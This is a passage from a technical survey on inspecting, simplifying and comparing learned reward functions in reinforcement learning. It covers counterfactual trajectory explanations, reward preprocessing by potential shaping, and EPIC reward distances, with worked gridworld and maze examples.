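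Testing with hand-made inputs requires someone to think of the right ones, and some show situations that could never arise. Wehner and colleagues generate comparisons automatically, using only situations the agent can reach. Each explanation shows two short trajectories that begin in the same state, and the average reward per step for each. In their example, a car averages 4 if it drives straight ahead and 2 if it swerves towards the other lane. A viewer might conclude that the reward penalises swerving. Because the method compares trajectories rather than single states, it can also show how the reward scores plans that take several steps.

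There are far too many possible pairs to show them all, so the software scores each pair on six criteria adapted from research on explanations:

| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference in average reward |
| Proximity | Similar positions, actions and surroundings |
| Diversity | A length, starting time and direction of change unlike those of earlier pairs |
| State importance | A starting state in which the policy strongly prefers some actions |
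| Realisticness | A high average reward for the alternative, relative to the original |
| Sparsity | Short trajectories |

It rescales each score to between 0 and 1 and adds the scores using adjustable weights. The criteria conflict because very similar trajectories seldom get very different rewards.

The main algorithm, Monte Carlo trajectory optimisation, adapts a search method used in game-playing programs:

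1. Take a full trajectory from a policy trained on the learned reward, and treat every state in it as a possible starting point.
2. From that state, explore possible continuations. Each trial extends a promising one by an action, completes it with random actions, and scores the resulting pair. After ten trials, take the action with the best estimated score.
3. Repeat step 2 until the search chooses to stop or the episode ends.
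4. Pair the new trajectory with the stretch of the original that has the same starting point and length, and keep the best pair found from any starting point.

A faster algorithm, Deviate and Continue, forces the agent to depart from the original trajectory three times and then lets it follow its policy. The researchers also generated alternatives at random for comparison.

They tested all three algorithms in a gridworld that represents a burning building. The true reward was 10 for each of seven people the agent rescued and 1 for each step it used a fire extinguisher. AIRL learned a reward from 1,000 expert demonstrations, and each algorithm then produced 1,000 pairs to explain the learned reward.

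The researchers trained a neural network on 800 of the pairs instead of asking people what they had understood. The network received 46 hand-picked features of each trajectory, such as how many people the agent had saved and how far it was from the extinguisher. It learned to predict each trajectory's average reward and the difference between the two. If the explanations were informative, its predictions for new pairs should match the learned reward.

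The network learned most from the pairs that the full search had produced and by far the least from the random ones. But its predictions never correlated with the learned reward above 0.60, which leaves at least 64% of the variation unexplained. The full search was also the slowest method, at about 15 seconds per pair, compared with 5 for Deviate and Continue. Giving more weight to validity improved the network's predictions more reliably than giving more weight to any other criterion. When the researchers replaced the network with a simple linear model, correlations dropped to between 0.1 and 0.4, and Deviate and Continue did better than the full search, so the best kind of explanation may depend on the recipient.

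Wehner and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't prove the pairs would help a person. People can keep track of far fewer features than a network can, so short and simple comparisons may matter more to them. The experiment covered only one learned reward in one environment. That reward was noisy and often gave different values to situations that looked alike, which may account for some of the poor predictions.

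Two further problems limit what the pairs can establish. The network only had to predict the reward, which is different from noticing that it is wrong. The pairs can also lead someone to mistake shaping for a preference. In the shaped corridor described earlier, someone who saw a move from A to B paired with a stay in A would conclude that the designer values the move itself.

The method also has to return the environment to an earlier state, which is easy in a simulation and often impossible outside one. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that counterfactual explanations of policies have also been limited to simple settings such as gridworlds and Atari games. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of language models' reward models by adding a behaviour to one response and removing it from another.

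### How well people can judge a reward

Two small user studies suggest that how information about a reward is presented to people makes a large difference. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, asked 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of hand-written rewards for an agent that has to find food and water on a 4-by-4 grid. The rewards depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so they were far simpler than a neural network.

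Participants first saw 12 trajectories that an expert had supposedly ranked. Given only the rewards and this ranking, they picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than guessing. The success rate rose to 93% when they also saw a score for how well each reward agreed with the ranking, and to 95% with a chart of the disagreements.

The score is a rank correlation. For example, a reward might give a return of 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash then has an average return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would prefer to stay parked. The reward's ranking matches theirs on five of the six pairs of options and differs on one, which gives a score of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

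The improvement was this large partly because Muslimani and colleagues derived the expert's ranking, which the score relies on, from the same measure of success they used to decide which reward was better. A real expert's ranking would be less accurate and would take time to produce. The 65% figure is more relevant to direct inspection because it shows that even experienced people can misjudge a one-line reward.

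*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies how people correct a reward once they know where it is weak. Twelve participants taught a robot arm to carry a mug while keeping it upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and a person. The existing demonstrations had neglected one of these aims. Before giving new demonstrations, participants received no guidance, watched the robot act on its current reward, or read a sentence naming the feature the robot was uncertain about.

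Only the explanatory sentence led to better rewards. On a normalised scale of true reward, the average result rose by 0.021 after the explanation. It fell by 0.016 after the robot's rollout, about as much as with no guidance (0.018).

The improvement was small, and the explanation was not its only possible cause, because the learning algorithm also gave the named feature more weight in the demonstrations of participants who had read the sentence. The reward was a weighted sum of a few named features, so its weaknesses were easy to describe in words. Describing the weaknesses of a network that takes pixels as input is much harder. The researchers also made sure the sentence named the right feature, but in practice software would have to find that feature itself. Merker and colleagues do this by looking for features that vary unusually widely across the demonstrations, a sign that the demonstrator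 did not care about them or did not pay attention to them.

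## Rewriting a reward into a simpler equivalent before viewing it

Potential shaping can highlight parts of a saliency map without affecting behaviour, and a decision tree fitted to a reward can leave out its faults. Jenner and Gleave address both problems with reward preprocessing, which rewrites the reward before anyone looks at it. They search for an easy-to-read reward among all those that lead to the same behaviour, and plot it instead of the original. Because the two are equivalent, any fault in the original that affects behaviour is still present in the rewritten version. An engineer can still use saliency maps and other tools on the rewritten reward.

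### Which rewards are equivalent and which are simple

The engineer has to make two choices. She chooses an equivalence relation, written ~, which fixes the changes she is willing to make to the reward. She also chooses a cost J, which should be higher for rewards that are harder to read. The method then looks for the cheapest reward r̂ that is equivalent to the learned reward r:

r′ = arg min J(r̂), over all r̂ ~ r

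Jenner and Gleave transform rewards only by potential shaping, because it preserves the best policies under any dynamics. Multiplying the reward by a positive number would also preserve these policies, but Jenner and Gleave don't rescale rewards because their plots can show rewards of any size.

The cost function is harder to choose because no formula captures everything that makes a reward readable. A sparse reward, which is 0 on most steps, is easy to read because only a few steps have a nonzero value. A reward that is 5 in one half of a room and 7 in the other is also easy to read, though it is never 0. Jenner and Gleave therefore recommend using several cost functions, each capturing a different kind of readability, and showing the engineer the reward that minimizes each one.

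Their sparsity cost is

J_sparse(r) = E[f(r(s, a, s′))], with f(x) = |x| or f(x) = log(1 + |x|)

The average is over a coverage distribution, which is the weighted set of transitions on which the engineer examines the reward. Counting the non-zero rewards would be a more literal measure of sparsity, but the count stays the same when a reward shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4, so an optimiser would have no gradient to follow. Also, few learned rewards are exactly 0, because of noise.

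The version with |x| is called the L1 cost. It assigns the same cost to one reward of 4 as to four rewards of 1. The logarithmic version assigns them costs of 1.61 and 2.77, so it favours a few large rewards over many small ones.

The smoothness cost compares each reward with the next one along a trajectory:

J_smooth(r) = E[f(r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) − r(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₂))]

This cost uses the same two choices of f. When it is low, the reward changes little from step to step, and the engineer can follow the trend without studying every value. Other displays may need different costs. For a saliency map, Jenner and Gleave suggest making the reward's gradients sparse, so that only a few parts of the input are bright.

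### Learning the potential

Potential shaping makes the search simple, because every equivalent reward corresponds to some potential Φ. The algorithm adjusts the potential by gradient descent:

1. Sample transitions from the coverage distribution and record the learned reward r(s, a, s′) for each.
2. Create a potential Φ, either as a table with one number per state or as a small neural network. Set it to 0 in terminal states.
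3. Compute r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for every sampled transition.
4. Calculate the average cost of these new rewards, and change Φ slightly in the direction that lowers it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the cost stops falling, then plot r′.

The learned rewards are fixed numbers throughout, and only the potential changes. The algorithm therefore never needs to look inside the reward model or compute its derivatives. It works equally well if the reward comes from a neural network, a piece of code or a remote service that returns only a score. (A cost based on the reward's gradients would lose some of this generality.)

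In the shaped corridor from earlier, moving from A to B earned 1.2, moving back earned −0.7 and staying in A earned 0.3. Raising the potential of A by 0.1 changes these rewards to 1.1, −0.61 and 0.29. All three are closer to 0, and the sum of their absolute values falls by 0.2, so minimizing the L1 cost pushes the potential of A upwards.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy even when the potential is a poor one. If the optimisation fits the potential badly, the rewritten reward is harder to read than necessary but still equivalent to the original.

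### The cheapest rewards in the corridor

The corridor has eight possible transitions: three steps forward, two steps back, and staying in A, B or C. The designer's reward is 1 for entering G, which ends the episode, and 0 for everything else. All the rewards below are equivalent to it, and each of the last three minimises a different cost, with equal weight on every transition (or, for smoothness, on every pair of consecutive ones):

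| Step | Designer's reward | Shaped by distance | Lowest L1 cost | Smoothest | Lowest sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | −0.111 | −0.081 |
| B to C | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | −0.111 | −0.068 |
| C to G | 1 | 2 | 0 | −0.111 | 0.064 |
| B back to A | 0 | −0.7 | −0.171 | −0.111 | −0.100 |
| C back to B | 0 | −0.8 | −0.19 | −0.111 | −0.116 |
| Stay in A | 0 | 0.3 | −0.081 | −0.111 | −0.090 |
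| Stay in B | 0 | 0.2 | −0.09 | −0.111 | −0.091 |
| Stay in C | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.111 | −0.094 |
| Sum of absolute values | 1 | 6.4 | 0.632 | 0.889 | 0.705 |

Shaping by distance raised the sum of absolute rewards from 1 to 6.4. One might expect the L1 cost to undo the shaping and return to the designer's reward, but it goes further. It reaches its minimum of 0.632 when the potentials, added to the designer's reward, are 0.81 for A, 0.9 for B and 1 for C. (Starting from the shaped reward, they have to be 3.81, 2.9 and 2, because they must first cancel the old potentials of −3, −2 and −1.)

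These potentials are the best returns available from each cell, so the result is the advantage. It shows what the best policy does but not that G is the goal, so preprocessing the designer's own reward would make it less readable. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the equivalent in maximum-entropy learning "myopic". There, the reward is a multiple of the logarithm of the policy, and the best return from every state is 0, so an agent can choose well by looking only at its next reward.

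Minimizing the smoothness cost gives a different reward. A potential of 1.111 in A, B and C makes the reward −0.111 for every step, and the smoothness cost is 0 because the reward never changes. This can be read as a time penalty, and it describes the task correctly, since an agent that loses 0.111 per step should reach G as soon as it can. But the engineer has to know that the episode ends at G, because the step into G now has the same reward as any other.

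These results support the advice to look at several versions of the reward. The designer's reward shows where the goal is, the advantage shows which moves are mistakes, and the time penalty shows that speed matters. All three are valid forms of the same reward.

Small changes to the set-up can also change which reward has the lowest cost. Under the logarithmic sparsity cost, the advantage totals 0.591 and the designer's reward 0.693. If the reward at G were 10 instead of 1, the designer's reward would have the lower cost, at 2.40 against 3.99. Scale doesn't affect the ranking under the L1 cost, because multiplying all the rewards by 10 multiplies every candidate's cost by 10. The logarithmic cost also has local minima, so with a goal reward of 1, gradient descent starting from the designer's reward would stay there even though the advantage has a lower cost.

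The corridor's length also affects which reward has the lowest L1 cost. With five cells before G instead of three, the designer's reward has the lowest, at 1, and the advantage has 1.063. The advantage's L1 cost rises because a longer corridor has more wrong moves to penalise, while the designer's reward still marks only one goal.

The choice of transitions can matter even more. If the engineer samples only the steps of an expert who walks straight to G, the advantage is 0 on every step. Its cost is then 0 however long the corridor is, and she would see a flat line from which she could learn nothing about the goal.

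The last column of the table comes from a theorem in *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022). In a finite environment with fixed weights, every set of rewards related by potential shaping contains exactly one with the lowest sum of squares. For that reward, the rewards for steps out of each non-terminal state add up to γ times the rewards for steps in. In cell A, the rewards for steps out total −0.081 − 0.090 = −0.171. The rewards for steps in total −0.100 − 0.090 = −0.190, and 0.9 × −0.190 = −0.171.

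These are linear equations, one per state, so a computer can solve them without gradient descent. A unique answer is useful for comparing rewards, but it isn't always the easiest to read. In the corridor, it gives every transition a non-zero reward, although only the step into G gets a positive one.

### Removing shaping that the researchers had added

Jenner and Gleave first tested their method on simple rewards that they had deliberately made complicated, so they knew a simple equivalent existed. They used a 10-by-10 gridworld and drew each reward as a heatmap. A circle in the middle of each cell shows the reward for staying there, and four triangles around it show the rewards for leaving in each direction. The heatmap shows the whole reward function, so a reader can check every value for faults.

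In the Goal environment, the reward was 1 on a square in the top right corner and 0 elsewhere. The researchers shaped it in three ways, using the Manhattan distance to the goal (the number of horizontal and vertical steps), the negative of that distance, and a random number for each cell. The reward shaped with random numbers was especially confusing to look at. Preprocessing brought all three shaped rewards close to the original, and it left the unshaped reward largely unchanged.

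The corridor example suggests why minimising the L1 cost did not replace this goal reward with the advantage. A 10-by-10 grid has so many possible wrong moves that penalising them all would give a much higher L1 cost than rewarding one square.

In the Path environment, the reward encouraged the agent to follow a diagonal path to the goal. This is a harder case for a sparsity cost because the original reward was not sparse. Shaping largely hid the path, and preprocessing recovered a reward similar to the original. The original had a fairly high L1 cost, but its shaped versions had even higher ones. A sparsity cost can therefore help even when the original reward isn't sparse, as long as the unwanted shaping increases that cost.

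The choice between L1 and logarithmic costs made very little difference in these tests. The main plots use L1 for sparsity and the logarithm for smoothness, a combination that worked slightly better. On the Path reward, the logarithmic sparsity cost gave a slightly less symmetric result.

### Preprocessing learned rewards

Learned rewards are a harder test because they may have no simple equivalent. Jenner and Gleave learned rewards for both gridworlds from simulated preference comparisons and, using AIRL, from an expert policy's trajectories. The true reward determined the comparisons, so human mistakes or opinions could not have confused the results.

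The rewards learned from comparisons still looked very noisy after preprocessing. The goal was usually somewhat easier to see than before, but neither version was easy to understand. AIRL's rewards were even further from the true reward, and shaping could not remove the difference.

Missing data may be part of the explanation. The heatmaps and the costs weight every possible transition equally, but an expert's trajectories cover only some of them. A reward could be right where the expert goes and arbitrary elsewhere, and its heatmap would look bad. This would still be a concern, since a policy trained from scratch visits some of the other cells.

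The next test was mountain car, a standard control task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to build enough speed to climb out of a valley. The car's position and velocity vary continuously, so no heatmap can show every transition. Jenner and Gleave instead plotted the reward over time during five episodes of expert driving.

Two reward models were learned from simulated comparisons. The simulated judge used the true reward for one model and, for the other, the true reward shaped with the optimal value function, which imitates people who give credit for progress. In both cases the judge made random errors, but fewer when the difference in reward was larger.

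Preprocessing simplified both reward curves, more so for the model trained on shaped preferences, but both remained noisy. The sparsity cost worked better than the smoothness cost here, and the L1 and logarithmic versions again gave nearly the same results.

Jenner and Gleave base their conclusion on pictures of rewards before and after preprocessing, judging by eye which are simpler. They didn't measure whether the rewritten rewards helped people find faults faster or more often. L1 cost isn't a reliable measure of readability either, because in the corridor the reward with the lowest L1 cost hides the goal. In the shaped gridworlds, the visual differences are clear enough to make the conclusion convincing. For the noisy learned rewards, a user study would be more informative than more pictures.

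### Why leftover noise is a finding

Preprocessing can be informative even when the reward stays complicated. A learned reward can look complicated because it is the right reward with shaping added, in which case an agent trained on it should behave well, or because it contains errors. Jenner and Gleave argue that because shaping could not remove the noise, the learning algorithms had not simply found a complicated but valid version of the true reward.

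A potential can absorb little noise because it has fewer adjustable numbers than the agent has possible moves. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025), which also treats removing shaping as a necessary step before evaluating rewards, points out that an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves in a 10-by-10 grid. The exact number is 360, or 460 if staying in a cell counts as a move. The potential has one adjustable number per cell, so 100 in all.

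If every transition has an independent random error of the same typical size, the best choice of those 100 numbers removes on average only 100/460, or about 22%, of the total squared error. No potential can remove the remaining 78%. The right choice does remove shaping completely, so a reward that barely improves must have been complicated mainly because of something other than shaping.

An engineer can also check this without optimising anything. Jenner and colleagues compare pairs of two-step routes with the same start and end states, and call the difference in discounted reward the curl. Shaping adds the same amount to both routes, so it never changes the curl. In the shaped corridor, going from B to C and back earns 1.1 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = 0.38, and staying in B for two steps earns 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38. Both routes earn 0 under the designer's reward, so the curl is 0 under both rewards.

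Suppose a learned reward matches the shaped one except that it gives 0.5 for moving from B to C instead of 1.1. The trip to C and back now earns −0.22, while staying still earns 0.38. No potential can remove this gap of 0.60, so preprocessing may spread the error over several nearby transitions but can't make the two routes equal. The engineer can then ask whether the designer wanted the agent to prefer staying still to going to C and back.

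An error of this kind isn't always harmful. If errors of up to 0.06 per transition were added to the designer's reward, in any combination, walking straight to G would still be the best policy. The error in the example is ten times that size, and walking to G is still best. Leftover noise is evidence that the learned reward is not equivalent to a simple one, but the engineer needs other evidence to find out how much damage the error would do.

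She also has to rule out that a simple reward exists but the optimiser failed to find it. In a gridworld with a table of potentials, this is unlikely with the L1 cost, which has no local minima to get stuck in. Jenner and Gleave checked for this in mountain car by applying the method to versions of the true reward that they had shaped by hand. When the potential was linear in the car's state, they recovered the true reward exactly, apart from a constant. For a more complex potential, preprocessing greatly simplified the shaped reward but did not fully recover the true one, and the L1 costs did worse than the logarithmic ones. Some of the roughness left in the learned curves could therefore be shaping that the method missed.

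In mountain car, the method could also remove too much, because it fitted the potential on the same kind of expert trajectories that the plots show. If no two of those trajectories pass through exactly the same state, a flexible enough potential could equal the remaining learned return at every point. This would make every plotted reward 0 and hide both noise and real faults. The small networks that Jenner and Gleave used cannot fit every fluctuation, so how much noise remains probably depends partly on network size. An engineer could guard against this problem by fitting the potential on some trajectories and plotting others, and by including some from non-expert policies.

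### Allowing more changes to the reward

Potential shaping may be too strict for an engineer who knows exactly where the agent will work. With fixed dynamics, she could also use S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average the same. The vacuum cleaner that earned −9 for crossing the rug and 11 for getting stuck could instead earn 1 for trying to cross, whatever the outcome. Skalse and Abate describe how to choose one reward from all those that differ by shaping and S′-redistribution, by taking the one with the smallest norm (a measure of overall size).

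The extra freedom makes rewards simpler by hiding how they would behave in other environments. The −9 and 11 were signs that the reward would fail if someone flattened the rug, and the rewritten version no longer contains them.

In the earlier example, rooms A, B and C were worth 3, 2 and 1 to the user but 3, 1 and 2 under the learned reward. If the engineer assumes that A is always reachable and only needs to preserve the best choice, she can rewrite the learned reward as 1, 0 and 0. The result is simpler, but it no longer shows that the learned reward swapped B and C. Jenner and Gleave expect that allowing a larger set of changes might remove more of the noise, but warn that the result might no longer have the same best policy under other dynamics.

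They also suggest an intermediate approach for engineers who know only some facts about the dynamics. For example, an engineer may know that a robot can move only between neighbouring cells without knowing where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues showed that this kind of knowledge usually does not help. Even when the engineer knows that certain transitions are impossible, potential shaping is still the only addition that always preserves the best policies, apart from rewards for the impossible transitions themselves. Their proof requires that wherever a state can lead to two different states, the agent might be able to choose between them by taking different actions. To simplify the reward further, the engineer needs to know more, such as the probabilities of different outcomes.

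### Finding the simplest reward behind a policy

The same search can start from behaviour instead of a learned reward. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, take an expert's policy and known dynamics and look for the simplest reward that would produce that policy. They assume a maximum-entropy expert, so each candidate is the logarithm of the policy (the "myopic" reward) plus shaping that uses the average potential of the next state. In effect, they shape the myopic reward into a simpler one.

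Shehab and colleagues allow the reward to change over time. For example, an agent might explore, then become thirsty and head for water, then go home. One of the quantities they minimize is the number of times the reward changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the episode, finds the longest final stretch that a single unchanging reward can explain, then starts a new stretch and repeats. They prove that this gives the fewest possible changes and that the running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

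Their other objective is to minimise the number of features, such as "at home" and "at the water", needed to describe the reward at all times. This is hard to do directly, so they minimise a convex approximation.

They tested both costs on a grid of 5 by 5 cells over 50 time steps. With the exact policy, the algorithm found all five changes in the reward. With a policy estimated from demonstrations, it needed millions of them:

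| Demonstrations | Average number of changes found (true number 5) |
|---|---|
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 |

Even small errors in the estimated policy can destroy the simple structure of the true reward, so Shehab and colleagues also accept rewards that fit the estimate only within a margin of error. The margin is wider when there is less data, which allows simpler rewards. A simple result may therefore mean either that the expert's reward is simple or that there are too few demonstrations to show that it isn't.

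The feature-based reward transferred well when the researchers added barriers or "sticky" cells to the grid. In a sticky cell, the agent stays put 80% of the time whatever action it takes. They scored each policy by the log-probability it gave to trajectories from a policy trained on the true reward, where closer to 0 is better. With barriers, the feature-based reward scored −1.252, almost the same as the true reward's −1.250, while the better of two earlier methods scored −1.324. With sticky cells, the feature-based reward scored −1.244, the true reward −1.222, and the better earlier method −1.278.

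When the true reward has a simple structure, looking for that structure can resolve ambiguity that the demonstrations leave. The pictures of the recovered features call for more caution, because many sets of features describe the same reward equally well. The researchers aligned theirs with the true features before plotting them, which is impossible when the true features are unknown.

### Easy to read but hard to learn from

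Equivalent rewards have the same best policies, but a learning algorithm may find those policies from one reward and not from another. An engineer might approve the rewritten reward, train on the learned one, and get behaviour they would not have expected from either. Jenner and Gleave consider this problem most serious in environments where training is already difficult. They also note that shaping's effect on an algorithm's performance is hard to reason about.

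Recent experiments confirm that potential-based shaping can help or hurt learning. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on keeping agents safe while they learn, tested two forms of it in a gridworld. With the paper's own algorithm, one form made learning more stable and led to the best policy, while the other made it slightly unstable and led to a worse policy. With a different algorithm, both forms caused training to collapse to the safest possible policy, which earned no reward.

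Sparse rewards are often the easiest to read but the hardest to learn from. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between simplicity and the detailed feedback that efficient learning needs. An engineer can avoid the trade-off by preprocessing the reward and keeping both versions, one to read and one to train on. She can also plot the potential that relates them. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes, a learned potential represents which states the system rates as worth approaching, so it may show what kind of progress the learned reward encourages.

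*GRACE* (2025) takes the opposite approach, using a language model to turn demonstrations into a reward written as computer code, which people can read from the start. Agents occasionally failed to learn the right behaviour from this code, so the researchers had the language model add shaping terms, which greatly improved learning speed and final performance.

Shaping terms written this way are safe only if they have the potential-based form, and a language model may not use that form. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* lists automatic checks for it as a promising research problem. One such check would be to subtract the old reward from the new one and test whether the difference adds up to the same total on any two two-step routes with the same start and end. In the corridor, a bonus of 1 for every forward step adds 1 to the trip from B to C and back,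 but nothing to staying in B for two steps. The bonus fails the check, so the engineer can catch the problem before training an agent that moves back and forth to collect it.

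## Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Rewriting a reward makes it easier to read, but someone still has to read it. An engineer with ten reward models may also want to know which are nearly the same, or which is closest to a reward she trusts. For that she needs a number that is small when two rewards lead to the same behaviour and large when they don't.

### Why the plain difference misleads

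Straight-line distance is a poor measure of whether two rewards lead to the same choices. Suppose three rooms are worth 3, 2 and 1 to the user. One learned reward gives them 30, 20 and 10, and another gives them 1.9, 2 and 2.1. The first is 33.7 away from the user's values but leads to the choices the user wants, while the second is only 1.6 away and reverses them. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that this mismatch has no limit. Multiplying a reward by a large positive constant moves it as far away as you like without changing how it ranks policies. A reward and its negative rank policies in opposite orders, but the distance between them can be arbitrarily small if both are tiny.

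Correlation ignores scale. The Pearson distance turns the correlation ρ between two sets of numbers into a distance between 0 and 1:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance from the user's values is 0 for a reward that values the rooms at 30, 20 and 10, and 1 for the reversed values. A reward that swaps the second and third rooms, giving 3, 1 and 2, has a correlation of 0.5 with them and therefore a distance of 0.5. Two uncorrelated rewards are 0.71 apart.

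Potential shaping still affects the Pearson distance. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) simulated an agent that has to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. The Pearson distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.642, almost as large as for two unrelated rewards.

Correlating the returns of whole episodes instead of single rewards avoids this problem if every episode starts in the same state and runs long enough, because shaping then changes every return by the same amount. This method fails when the starting state varies. Gleave and colleagues tested it on an agent that moves along a line towards the middle from random starting points, and got a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards.

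### Removing the shaping first

EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, puts both rewards into a canonical form before correlating them. The canonical form of r is

r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently at random. The engineer chooses the distributions, and both states must have the same one. The three averages are the reward for going from s′ to a random state, for going from s to a random state, and for going from one random state to another. Replacing r by r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) changes the four terms as follows:

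| Term | What shaping adds |
|---|---|
| r(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γE[r(s′, A, S′)] | γ²E[Φ(S′)] − γΦ(s′) |
| −E[r(s, A, S′)] | −γE[Φ(S′)] + Φ(s) |
| −γE[r(S, A, S′)] | −γ²E[Φ(S′)] + γE[Φ(S)] |

The terms Φ(s), γΦ(s′) and γ²E[Φ(S′)] cancel, which leaves γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S′)]. This difference is zero because S and S′ have the same distribution.

Suppose the task in the corridor of cells A, B, C and G now never ends, and every step into G has a reward of 1. If the random draws pick each cell with equal probability, the average reward for a jump from any cell to a random one is 0.25. With γ = 0.9, the canonical form is r + 0.225 − 0.25 − 0.225, which is 0.75 for steps into G and −0.25 for all others. Shaping with potentials of −3, −2, −1 and 0 raises the reward for moving from A to B to 1.2. The average reward for a random jump becomes 1.9 from A, 0.9 from B, and 0.4 over all four starting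 cells. The canonical value for moving from A to B is then 1.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 1.9 − 0.9 × 0.4 = −0.25, the same as before shaping.

EPIC is the Pearson distance between the canonical forms of two rewards over a coverage distribution. Gleave and colleagues illustrated it with rewards for a 3-by-3 gridworld. Two of these, Sparse and Dense, look quite different but have a distance of 0, because Dense is Sparse after shaping and rescaling.

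Another two rewards, Path and Cliff, have the same optimal policy if the agent always moves where it intends to, so they could look equivalent in rollouts. Their EPIC distance is 0.27. Cliff gives a penalty of 4 for falling off an edge, and if the floor is slippery enough, its optimal policy is to walk along the top row instead of the middle one, even though this incurs a penalty of 1. The EPIC distance reveals this difference without simulating a slippery floor.

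### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that the EPIC distance limits regret. If an agent follows an optimal policy for reward r₂ when r₁ is the true reward, then

regret ≤ 16K‖r₁‖₂ D(r₁, r₂)/(1 − γ)

where ‖r₁‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward. The number K expresses how well the coverage distribution matches what the two optimal policies do. For every transition and every time step, K times the transition's weight in the coverage distribution must be at least the probability that either policy makes that transition at that time. If either policy ever makes a transition with zero weight, no K is large enough and the guarantee disappears.

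The bound holds under any dynamics that meet the coverage condition, whereas a rollout tests only one environment. But the bound is very loose. If every reward is 1 or −1, no policy can have a regret above 2/(1 − γ), so the bound adds information only when the distance is below 1/(8K). K is at least 1, so the distance has to be below 0.125 even with perfect coverage. Uniform coverage of 100 states and 4 actions can require a K of 40,000, and the distance would then have to be below about 0.000003. The theorem shows that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but an engineer can't use it to decide whether a distance of 0.05 is good enough.

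### Distances and returns in a maze

For practical evidence, Gleave and colleagues used PointMaze, the task from the AIRL experiments in which a point has to get round a wall. They learned four rewards from simulated data. One came from regression on correct reward values, one from preference comparisons, and two from AIRL. They then trained new policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The distances below are in thousandths, and returns closer to zero are better:

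| Reward | Distance, random coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | True return, same maze | True return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons | 68.7 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | 572 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 776 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage (planted fault) | 17.0 | 397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

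Random coverage comes from a policy that acts at random. Mixed coverage comes from one that keeps switching between random and expert actions.

Of the four learned rewards, the two with small distances from the true reward produced good policies in both mazes, while the two AIRL rewards failed in both. Distance and regret also fell together as the reward models learned. But the results form two widely separated groups, so they don't show that small differences in distance matter. The comparison reward was nearly twice as far from the true reward as the regression reward, yet its policies did about as well in the first maze and better in the changed one. In the changed maze, policies trained on either of these rewards also beat those trained on the true reward, which again shows that rollouts can be an unreliable test of a reward.

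Judging a learned reward only by the policy trained alongside it can hide faults, as the AIRL results show. The policy that AIRL trained alongside its state-only reward scored −5.43, nearly as good as a policy trained on the true reward, but a new policy trained on the finished reward scored only −27.3. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the reward is reasonable on the transitions its own policy takes but not on the others that a new policy tries early in training. Their state-only reward also did far worse in the changed maze than the original AIRL experiments reported, so the score may reflect this training run more than AIRL in general.

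EPIC can also save time. On the line task, a rough version made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training policies on the rewards would have taken over four hours. However, it needed about 17 million evaluations of the reward functions because it combined 4,096 sampled transitions with 4,096 random draws. That many evaluations take little compute for a small function but a lot for a network with billions of parameters.

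### A fault outside the examined transitions

Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage, the last row of the table, as a hard case for their own method. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. Policies trained on Mirage failed as badly as those trained on the worst AIRL reward.

The random policy seldom reaches that spot, so under random coverage Mirage has a distance of 17.0, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 35.2. An engineer choosing the closest of the five imperfect rewards would have chosen Mirage. Coverage from the expert alone is even worse at detecting the fault, giving a distance of 0.05, because the expert walks straight to the goal. Mixed coverage gives a distance of 397 because the expert's actions take the agent round the wall and the random ones make it stray from the route, so it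 visits the faulty region often enough for the fault to affect the distance.

Covering more transitions at random does not reliably solve the problem. Gleave and colleagues also tried four deliberately odd coverage distributions, including one that randomly combined states and next states and one that confined the agent to a small square away from the goal. Under all four, Mirage measured closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards did. In the small square, the regression reward also appeared farther from the true reward (705) than the state-action AIRL reward did (558).

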